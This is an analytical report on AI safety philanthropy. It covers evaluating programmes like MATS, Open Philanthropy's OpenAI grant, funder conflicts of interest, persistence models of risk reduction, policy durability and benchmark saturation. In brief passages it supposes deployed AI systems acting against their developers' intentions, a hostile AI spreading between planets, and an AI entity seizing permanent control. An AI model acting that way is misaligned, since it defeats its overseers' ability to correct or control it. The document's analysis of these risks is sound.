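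If MATS kept people in AI safety about as effectively as NIH grants kept scientists in medical research, admission would raise the share working in the field by about 12 percentage points, a useful effect but far smaller than 80%. One cohort would be too small to detect it reliably. In summer 2026 MATS offered about 120 places and put about 63 people on a waiting list. If 80% of those offered places and 68% of those on the waiting list entered the field, a comparison would have only about a 41% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With three cohorts of that size, the chance would be about 85%.

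MATS also doesn't have a single cut-off, because mentors rank the applicants to their own projects. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* notes that the method is less suitable when a funder often chooses lower-ranked applications over higher-ranked ones. The method may be easier to apply to a grantmaking fund. Managers at the ARM Fund, which funds work to reduce AI risk, score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average exceeds a threshold of about 2.5 to 3, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*.

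Even a large study would measure the effect only on people near the threshold. A programme might do most of its good through one or two outstanding participants, who would be far above it. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help. The effect near the threshold is still the relevant one for a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

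The comparison can also exaggerate a programme's benefit to the field. Ten people who narrowly got into a programme and ten who narrowly didn't might all apply for the same ten jobs. If the programme's graduates get all ten, the study will find an enormous effect, even though just as many people would have worked in AI safety without the programme. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask employers whom they would otherwise have hired.

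### The OpenAI grant and other disputed decisions

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

Critics say that a funder worried about AI catastrophe lent its name and money to OpenAI, which went on to lead the race to build more powerful systems. Defenders can answer that somebody would have funded OpenAI anyway, and that it was better to have a board member who took the danger seriously. The money alone probably changed little. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and received $1 billion from Microsoft, more than 30 times the $30 million grant. This weakens both the claim that the grant did great harm and any claim that it paid for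 safety work OpenAI could not otherwise have afforded.

The value of the grant therefore depends mostly on what the board seat achieved. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. A director concerned about safety may still have influenced many smaller decisions, but the episode suggests that a board seat gave less control over the company than a funder might have hoped in 2017. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the grant raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe, and people inside the company probably disagree about it.

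Scored predictions would not have settled whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was a mistake. Open Philanthropy could have correctly predicted that OpenAI would hire more safety researchers within three years even if the grant was a mistake.

Coefficient Giving is more critical of how slowly it expanded technical safety funding, and in October 2025 it described itself as playing catch-up. Its scored predictions could not have revealed this error, because they covered only grants it had made. A funder with an excellent record on such grants might still be neglecting the best opportunities in the field. To find such mistakes, it could also predict what will happen to the proposals it rejects, then check whether the projects got other funding and what they achieved.

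Other funders did some of the work that Open Philanthropy passed over, so the delay probably did less harm than its size suggests. They have also taken risks on projects that larger donors avoided. ARM Fund says its team, then at the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical. The videos have since reached hundreds of thousands of people. The other funders' scepticism is good evidence that the grant made a difference to the videos, but it doesn't show how the videos affected catastrophic AI risk.

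Outsiders seldom check such claims. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what became of the people the fund supported in two early rounds. He used public information and consulted no one about most proposals, partly to see how much an outsider could learn that way. This method can show that someone published a paper or started an organisation, but it can easily miss private advice to an AI company, or a researcher who found that an idea didn't work and told colleagues. Sempere kept a more detailed version private because a mistaken or harsh review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. His concern is understandable, but keeping the details private means other donors can learn less from the failures.

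### Who pays for the evidence

Funders rely on evidence from organisations they support. Open Philanthropy has funded forecasting projects since 2015 and uses forecasts in its own decisions. Its grantees have also produced data on AI trends, tests of dangerous abilities and half of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach. When several of these sources agree that the danger is growing, a donor should not count them as independent evidence.

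Much of the new money will come from donors with a further conflict of interest. The projected $40 billion a year in new American giving depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public, and Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. A donor whose fortune is in an AI company's shares could lose money if a grantee showed that the company's models were unsafe. The grantee might then lose its funding, even if the donor had never asked it to soften its findings.

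Organisations that study catastrophic risk have a reason to overstate the danger, because they attract more money when people are worried, while those that depend on AI wealth have a reason to understate it. A large fall in AI share prices could also cut safety budgets just when a disaster had shown why they were needed. But if AI advances quickly and AI companies prosper, donors will have the most money when the risk is probably highest.

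The direction of an investigator's bias determines which findings to discount. Suppose an honest investigator would report a serious problem in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 20% of cases where it isn't. A funder who starts with a 5% probability of danger should raise it to 17% after such a report, but only to 10% if the investigator is an alarmist who would also report a problem in 40% of safe cases. An investigator afraid of offending donors might suppress half of all such reports, whether or not they are correct. A report of danger from that investigator would be as convincing as one from the honest investigator, but the absence of a report would be much less reassuring. The probability should fall from 5% to 1.3% if the honest investigator reports no problem, but only to 3.4% if the timid one reports none.

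Funders can reply that hardly anyone else would pay for this evidence. Companies and governments have conflicts of interest too, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to find other donors. It has also published evidence that reflects badly on its own methods, including its staff's modest Brier score and Muehlhauser's finding that old long-range forecasts taught him little. This is good evidence that its funding doesn't simply produce findings it likes, but weaker evidence that its choice of questions is unbiased, because a funder can honestly publish every result and still never commission a study of whether its largest programme works.

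Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS but hasn't published them. He thinks they may be better than anything an outsider could produce, because judging safety research takes scarce expertise and the funder employs many of the people who have it. Readers of the audit objected that a grantmaker is not an impartial judge of its own grants, and that other donors can't learn from an investigation they can't see. These objections can hold even if Kidd is right. If Coefficient Giving published the calculations for its largest grants, outsiders could check the reasoning without repeating the research.

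Thomas-Walters also found that the richest training programmes tended to disclose the least. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including its least flattering estimate. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but does not define such a role. Kidd thinks AI Safety Camp needed the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little reason to commission one. If he is right, funders could get far more evidence by requiring it from the programmes they fund. Kidd says he would pay for an independent evaluator of AI safety work himself, but MATS would be one of the organisations evaluated.

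## Models of how long a reduction in risk keeps paying off

The value of a grant depends on how much risk it removes this year, how long the measure it funds keeps working, and how long humanity survives if the measure prevents a catastrophe. The measure might stop working after two years or last for fifty. The length of time it works is its persistence, T in the funding formula. If it prevents a catastrophe, humanity might still die out a century later from another cause, or might survive for a million years. For anyone who counts future generations, how long humanity survives affects V, the value at stake.

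### Measures that may lapse

Suppose a law cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each year there is a 10% chance that a government repeals it or companies find a way around it. The law is certain to work in the first year, 90% likely in the second, 81% likely in the third, and so on. These chances add up to 1/0.10, or ten years of protection on average, so the law removes about one percentage point of risk in total. If the yearly chance of repeal or evasion is 2%, the average is 50 years and the law removes about five points.

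The estimated cost of $2,500 per expected death avoided for the mathematicians' institute was based on ten years of protection. The cost would fall to $500 if the protection lasted fifty years and rise to $12,500 if it lasted only two. At $12,500, the donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should refuse to fund the institute.

A funder who is unsure of the lapse rate should average the expected durations of protection rather than the rates. If annual rates of 10% and 2% are equally likely, the expected durations are 10 and 50 years, which average 30. Using the average rate of 6% would give less than 17 years. The 2% rate contributes 25 of the 30 years, so most of the expected benefit depends on that optimistic rate being right.

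Lapse rates matter much less if the danger is brief. If the law can prevent a catastrophe only during the next ten years, it removes 0.65 points at the 10% lapse rate and 0.91 at the 2% rate. If it starts three years late, it removes 0.66 points at the 2% rate, about the same as a law that starts immediately and lapses at the 10% rate. For funders who expect the danger from AI to peak within a decade, delay is therefore at least as great a concern as repeal.

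### The same risk in every century

The value of the future depends on later risks in a less obvious way. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model, each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. (In the funding formula, r was the share of the risk that a grant removes. Here that share is f.) The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance that humanity survives it:

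v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1% a century.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value, v, plus a future that is again worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r, so the project is worth

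f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk, but the future that the project might save is shorter by the same factor. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing all of it is worth only v.

Even if the project cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, it would be worth only 0.56v when the risk is 20%, because humanity would still face an 18% risk each century and would probably not last long. Thorstad also considers a future that becomes more valuable over time. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first, cutting the risk by a tenth for one century is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% and about 50,000v when it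 is 0.2%. So if a project removes the same fraction of the risk in either case, people who think the risk is permanently high have less reason to care about reducing it than people who think it is low.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good works, but the work still has value in his model. At a constant risk of 20% per century, lowering this century's risk by one basis point is worth 0.05% of the value of a century, the equivalent of 18 more days of existence for all of humanity. With 8 billion people, that is 400 million years of life, more than twelve times the 32 million healthy years that the same reduction would save among people now alive. So a grant that is worth its cost for present lives alone is still worth its cost under his model.

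### The time of perils

The result changes completely if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, called such a period the time of perils. If the risk falls to e in every century after this one, surviving this century is worth v/e instead of v/r, and the project is worth

f × r × v/e

With r at 20%, f at 10% and e at 0.1%, this comes to 20v, 200 times the 0.1v of the constant-risk model. Reducing risk by one basis point is worth ten years of human existence instead of 18 days. A higher present risk again strengthens the case for the project, because r no longer cancels out.

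The perilous period also has to be short. If it lasts five centuries, a project that gets humanity through the first achieves its full value only if humanity also survives the other four, and at a 20% risk per century the chance of that is 41%. The table shows the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth, in multiples of v. The figures for periods of two centuries or more are Thorstad's. His text gives 160v for a two-century period followed by a 0.1% risk, but his formula and his own table give 16v.

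| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. People who believe the risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so anyone who expects the risk to fall 200-fold has to explain why.

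Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that if a government with 5% of the world's people came to govern everyone, it would look after twenty times as many people, so its reasons to prevent extinction would grow at most twentyfold. Others hope that settling other planets would protect humanity from any single disaster. Settlements would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with a total risk of one in six. Distance would also be poor protection against a hostile AI system that could travel between planets.

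One reader who commented on the paper's online version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, found it absurd to treat even 0.01% a century as a low permanent risk, since humanity would then have almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. He added that engineers often make machines thousands of times less likely to fail. This shows that very large reductions are possible, but engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and no one would survive an extinction to study it.

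### Whether advanced AI would end the perils

Nick Bostrom makes the most direct argument that AI would make the future safe. He argues that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other existential risk, for example by watching every laboratory that might make a pathogen and stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions for one paper, so his objections don't address the version of the hypothesis that matters most to a funder of AI safety.

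It still has serious weaknesses. If an entity with that much power had bad aims, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could never remove it. An entity with good aims would have to keep both its power and those aims for roughly a thousand centuries to bring the later risk down to 0.1% a century. No institution has come close to doing that, although an AI system that can copy itself exactly might be more stable than a human government.

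AI could also lower the risk by speeding up protective technology, such as vaccines and ways to detect new diseases. But protective technology can be dangerous. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection, which Ord advises against researching because people could use it to send asteroids towards Earth. AI systems that find flaws in software pose a similar problem, because attackers can use them too.

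A third argument is that people will give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. AI could bring that change forward if it makes the world much richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who balances consumption against safety while technology keeps making the world more dangerous. The yearly risk first rises, because safety isn't yet worth the consumption given up for it, and then falls towards zero. It falls fast enough to make permanent survival possible only if doubling people's income more than halves the value of an extra dollar to them, which fits the evidence the paper cites. In the paper's illustration, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering an existential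 catastrophe of its own making.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this argument for attributing the risk to consumption, when most people who worry about extinction blame technology. In the newer model, technology drives the risk, which answers that objection. He also objected that the model's planner spends the right amount on safety, whereas real countries have a reason to let others pay, and this is harder to answer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusions, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that current policy is far from the best.

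None of these arguments makes a permanent 200-fold fall in risk likely, but even an unlikely fall can account for most of the project's value to a funder who counts future generations. With a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the project is worth 2.09v, and 96% of that comes from the case where the risk falls. That case would supply less than half of the value only if its probability were under 0.5%. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall this far, but they don't justify a probability under 0.5%, especially since he leaves out Bostrom's argument.

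### Tarsney's model of cancelled effects

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tests this view against the objection that nobody can predict such distant effects. He assumes that the best action is the one that does the most good in total, which favours longtermism, but otherwise tends to choose assumptions that count against it.

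The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes the central comparison in Tarsney's paper, between two ways a donor could spend $1 million. The donor can fund public health in the developing world, with an expected gain of 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health), or pandemic research that might prevent an existential catastrophe. The benefit of the research would last until a later event cancelled it, which Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. For example, humanity might survive the pandemic and then die out in a war. Or, if humanity had died out in the pandemic, another intelligent species might eventually have built a civilisation in its place, and the research would make no difference after that point.

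If such an event has a constant chance n of happening each year, the benefit lasts 1/n years on average, just as the law did. If humanity's value is also the same each year, the research is worth

d × v/n

where d is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe and v is now the value of one year of human existence.

How much the cancellation rate n matters depends on the price of reducing risk. Cotra's conservative price for pathogen research was $20 billion per basis point, at which $1 million lowers the risk by one in 200 million. With 8 billion people alive, that yields 40 expected life years for every year the effect lasts. The effect would have to last 250 years to match the public health programme, so the research does more good than the programme only if n is below 0.4% a year. At Sempere's median price for AI safety, $27 million per basis point, $1 million yields about 30,000 expected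 life years per year and overtakes the programme in about four months. At that price, the choice depends much less on n than on whether the price estimate is right.

Civilisation would need to survive only for centuries, not millions of years, to justify even Cotra's price. The astronomical figures come from assuming that civilisation grows. If humanity spreads into space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the value of the research becomes proportional to 1/n⁴ instead of 1/n, where n is the cancellation rate. Dividing that rate by ten would make the research 10,000 times as valuable.

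That makes unlikely possibilities dominate the total. A funder might be 99% confident that n is 0.1% a year and give a 1% chance to 0.01%. The lower rate then accounts for 9% of the expected value if humanity stays on Earth at its present size, and 99% if it spreads through space.

In a talk on *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney reports that longtermism mostly survives the challenge, but that much of the expected value may come from tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Whether a funder should act on such probabilities depends on its rule for making decisions, so better estimates of n would not settle the question. Those estimates would also be hard to get, because nobody has observed what ends civilisations that span many stars.

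One reader of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)* concluded that the paper slightly lowers the priority of existential risks other than extinction. That makes sense if people are more likely to recover from such catastrophes. For example, they might one day overthrow an AI-backed dictatorship that looked permanent. Preventing the dictatorship would then have a shorter-lived benefit than preventing extinction, which is irreversible.

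### The risk of waiting and the risk of moving on

The models so far treat risk as building up over time, but some risks come from taking a particular step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind state risk and the second transition risk. Nuclear arsenals create state risk, because a war could start in any year that they exist. As an example of transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use building an AI system with unknown but immediate effects in their slides (2025).

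Delay increases cumulative state risk. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 63% after a thousand years, and a world that stopped developing technology while facing that annual risk would be certain to suffer one eventually. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, jumping ten years ahead would raise the 65% chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points by skipping ten years of exposure. This gain depends on bringing forward every technology that matters, including the protective ones. Speeding up only the dangerous ones can make survival impossible.

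A delay has no direct effect on transition risk if each step is equally dangerous whenever people take it. Only a permanent halt removes the risk. Slowing down is safer if taking several steps at once is more dangerous than taking them in turn, for instance because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. But going faster can be safer if one safety measure covers several steps at once, as a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens would cover many experiments.

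AI creates both state risk and transition risk. In Gan's model of an AI company, the state risk is that a system already in use might act against its developers' intentions in any month, and the transition risk comes from training a stronger system whose behavior is unknown. Slowing down spreads the same training steps over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. The benefit of going slower comes from safety research done in the extra time, which can also protect later systems.

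Suppose, hypothetically, that building a very capable system carries a one-time risk of 5%, and other dangers add 0.1% a year. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point of risk, which is worthwhile if it lets researchers cut the 5% to less than about 4%. But if companies have already deployed systems that carry a 1% risk each month, waiting a single year adds about 11 points, more than twice the risk of building the new system. A pause therefore adds much less risk before dangerous systems are in use than after, unless it also takes those systems out of use.

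Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of the paper concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This result alone does not justify speeding up or rejecting a pause, though 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, uses it to argue for both. The safest rate could be positive and still be lower than the current one. The result also concerns technology as a whole, and a pause in training the most capable AI systems could allow work on vaccines and disease detection to continue.

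A funder choosing a safety measure also needs to know which kind of risk it addresses. A measure against state risk helps only while it lasts. Halving a risk of 0.1% a year for one year removes 0.05 percentage points of risk. A measure against transition risk has to be working when people make the transition, but it can lapse afterward without raising that risk. Halving the one-time 5% risk removes 2.5 percentage points if the measure is ready in time, and nothing if it arrives a year late.

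If the step is five years away and the measure is already in place, the measure may lapse before then. With a 10% yearly chance of lapsing, it has a 59% chance of still working at the step and reduces the risk by 1.5 points on average. With a 2% yearly chance, it reduces the risk by 2.3 points. A safety method that companies adopt just before the step could do more good than either of these measures, even if they abandoned it the following year.

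## Evidence on how long laws, institutions, research and careers last

The 2% and 10% yearly lapse rates in the safety law example are hypothetical, but economists have measured how long some American laws last, and there is rougher evidence about AI rules, research and organisations. A benefit can end because somebody reverses it (a new government repeals the safety law), because events overtake it (dangerous AI systems no longer fit the law's definitions), or because the same thing would have happened by then anyway (the legislature would have passed the law five years later without the grant). In the best data available, repeal accounts for less than half of the loss, although it is the most visible of the three.

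### Close referendums

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long policies last by comparing those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, among more than 800 American state policies that went to close referendums after 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). The votes came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would mostly have measured popularity, because popular policies are also more likely to survive, and to pass at a second attempt if they lose. Training programmes could use the same cut-off method on their applicants.

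| | Just after the vote | 100 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow winners in force | 100% | Just under 80% |
| Narrow losers in force | 0% | Just under 40% |
| Difference | 100 points | About 40 points |

A century later, policies that had passed were still about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force than policies that had failed, down from 100 points at the start. About 20 points of the decline came from policies that had passed but were no longer in force, and about 40 came from policies that had failed but passed later. Some of the 20 points reflect policies that legislators removed because they had become obsolete, not because anyone objected to them.

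Most policies that failed at first but eventually passed did so within the first few years or decades. After that, the gap between them and the policies that had passed at first shrank slowly. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect has a half-life of about 50 years, and thinks that passing a policy adds at least 100 years on average to the time it is in force. Charities estimating the value of a policy campaign had typically assumed about five years. Major policies lasted as long as minor ones, whether he judged their importance himself or used official forecasts of their cost.

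Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, also found that defeat is often temporary. They compared American municipalities that narrowly passed or rejected a land conservation measure. Those that rejected one later passed about 0.28 more such measures, on average, than those that passed one.

The 40-point gap already allows for the chance that the policy would have passed later, so a funder who also reduced the counterfactual share, c, for that reason would count it twice. The gap describes measures that somebody had already put on the ballot and could put there again. For a successful campaign that nobody else would ever have run, Freitas-Groff estimates a larger effect of around 60 points, on the strong assumption that winning has the same effect on a tenth attempt as on a first. When a policy has more than 55% support, the effect of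 passing it is about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because it would more often have passed eventually anyway.

### From ballot measures to AI laws

Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across policy topics, and in smaller samples of laws from Congress and referendums abroad. This is some reason to expect AI laws to persist too. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals of American federal statutes between 1877 and 2012, which also suggests that repeal is uncommon. But calculating a lapse rate would require knowing how many major statutes were in force each year, and the count doesn't show which laws would have passed anyway.

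The explanation that best fits the data is that these policies last because people stop thinking about the subject once the vote is over. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters grow to support a policy or that it creates its own supporters. Policies that directly affected more people or had more news coverage were less durable. AI will probably get more attention in five years than it does now, so an AI law is likely to be less durable than a typical state ballot measure.

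When a policy is easy to adjust, as taxes are, the losing side also more often gets a weaker version of it later. Legislators can adjust many parts of an AI law, including the fines, the deadlines and the size of the models it covers. If a funder helps to pass a strict law when a mild one would have passed within a few years anyway, the grant's lasting effect is only the difference between the two.

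An AI law can also stay in force after it stops being useful. Suppose a law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth as much. The law would still count as persistent in a study like this one. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies last so long that technological change may end their usefulness before political change does, and AI changes faster than most subjects of state referendums.

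### Reversals and survivals in AI policy

AI policy is too new for a study covering decades, but there has already been a clear reversal. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within hours of taking office. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which the government evaluates advanced models' hacking abilities before release and developers give agencies up to 30 days of early access.

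Founders Pledge concludes from the new order that governments have to respond to sufficiently capable models whatever their politics, and that only the adequacy of the response is in question. If that is right, a grant that brings about some government response makes little difference, because governments would have responded anyway. The money would do more good by making the response faster or better, which is what Founders Pledge says its grants are for.

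Company promises are easier to reverse than laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026, after 29 months. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

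The commitment had always been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the commitment had done little good while it lasted, so ending it did little harm.

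Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built, including software that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons, which it had switched on in May 2025. The commitments it dropped were mostly about later models. For example, it now only recommends that the whole industry protect models well enough to stop foreign governments from stealing them. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish them. The general idea has therefore outlasted its central promise, although Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

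Nine months after dropping its 2023 commitment, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It will also try out a 14-day wait before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's own steps as voluntary ones "which we hope to formalize over time". A funder who had paid to secure the 2023 commitment would struggle to say what the money had achieved, since Anthropic has now delayed a model without being bound to.

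The EU postponed its duties on "high-risk" AI systems before they took effect. They were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, and will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, so the delay has little effect on the risk of a global catastrophe. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models matter more to that risk. Founders Pledge expected the EU's AI Office to gain binding powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, which would make it the first regulator with such powers. The EU delayed some rules and strengthened others within the same few weeks, so a funder who counted only one of these changes would misjudge how durable its AI law is.

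The UK AI Security Institute shows how hard it is to credit a grant with an institution's survival. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work in defence of the country's AI safety institutions. It argued that political support for the institute had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. In October the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. That is nearly twice the institute's annual budget, which Mint's *AI oversight* puts at about £66 million.

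The think tank's campaign may have helped. But The Straits Times describes growing alarm about AI after security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that alarm might have protected the institute without any campaign. The grant could still have been a good bet when Founders Pledge made it, because few people could have known that the incidents were coming. The new money also doesn't make the institute permanent, since a later budget can cut its funding more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

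### How quickly AI research goes out of date

AI research becomes outdated more often than it is overturned. Benchmarks provide the clearest evidence because their scores have dates attached. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, so that it stays useful for longer. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best AI system scored within that range, solving about 5% of the problems, but Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months later.

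In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and scores are close to the highest that seem achievable. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as R grows. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

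By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The proportion was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks in the sample had secret questions.

The exact proportions are less reliable than the pattern. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with 400 questions as if it had only 20, to stop the largest tests from dominating the results. Using the real number moved more than 80% of the benchmarks to a different category, out of five, but changed their order much less. The index can also be high when all the models do equally badly. The sample left out benchmarks without reasonably current scores, so it probably misses many old ones that developers have abandoned.

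A benchmark can also fail because of its own faults. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in February 2026, about 18 months after releasing it. Akhtar and colleagues explain that the test rejected correct solutions to many of the problems that models often failed, and that scores increasingly depended on whether a model had seen the material in training. A grant to check and repair an existing benchmark may therefore keep it useful for as long as a new one would last.

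Once models pass a test of a dangerous ability, the test is no longer useful for comparing them. Passing is also a warning, but it may be an ambiguous one. Anthropic writes that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

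Methods and standards have a better chance of lasting, because people can apply them to the next model. METR has replaced many of its test tasks but kept the idea of a time horizon. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the benchmark study. The coalition has developed a common format for recording how a test was run and what it found, and the American government's AI testing centre has adopted it. The format could remain useful after every benchmark now recorded in it is obsolete, but it was adopted too recently to show that it will. Both examples are methods still in use, so to judge how often methods last, a funder would also need to know how many have been dropped.

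### How long people stay

A trained researcher can switch to a new problem when an old one stops mattering, which is the main reason to expect training to outlast a benchmark. But there is little evidence that trained researchers stay in AI safety. The placement figures that MATS and similar programmes publish describe alumni at one moment, so they don't distinguish people who leave the field a year later from people who stay for twenty years. Most of these programmes are less than ten years old, so they cannot yet have ten-year data like those on American medical researchers.

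Even good retention data could mislead a funder who counts jobs rather than the work people do. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where the crowd demanded a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic would record him as a departure, although he was still trying to reduce the danger from AI. Conversely, someone who leaves a safety nonprofit to train more powerful models might still appear in a survey as working in AI.

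People can also join the field without a training programme. Amodei says that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. MATS offered places to roughly as many people in the summer of 2026. Many of the staff presumably need little new training, so they can contribute sooner than students. But the company could move them back just as quickly, whereas a researcher at an independent institute can carry on if an AI company changes its priorities.

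### What remained after MacArthur left nuclear security

Philanthropy against nuclear war has a longer history, but one of its major funders, the MacArthur Foundation, has left the field after supporting it since the 1980s. Some of the foundation's early grants went to programmes that eventually led to the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Dismantling a missile has a lasting effect even if the law lapses and the foundation leaves, although a government can build another one.

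MacArthur's later grants aimed at results that were easier to undo or were never achieved. The foundation gave just over $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its report *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. A review then found no "line-of-sight", or clear path, to the programme's goals, which included an international agreement on material for nuclear weapons by 2030. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* adds that grantees had helped keep countries communicating, a benefit that lasts only while someone funds the meetings.

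The United States also withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the foundation had regarded as a promising example of diplomacy, in 2018, after a change of president. The deal got more attention than nearly all state ballot measures do, so its short life fits the finding that policies last longest when people stop thinking about them. An international AI agreement would probably be closer to the Iran deal than to a ballot measure in how much attention it gets.

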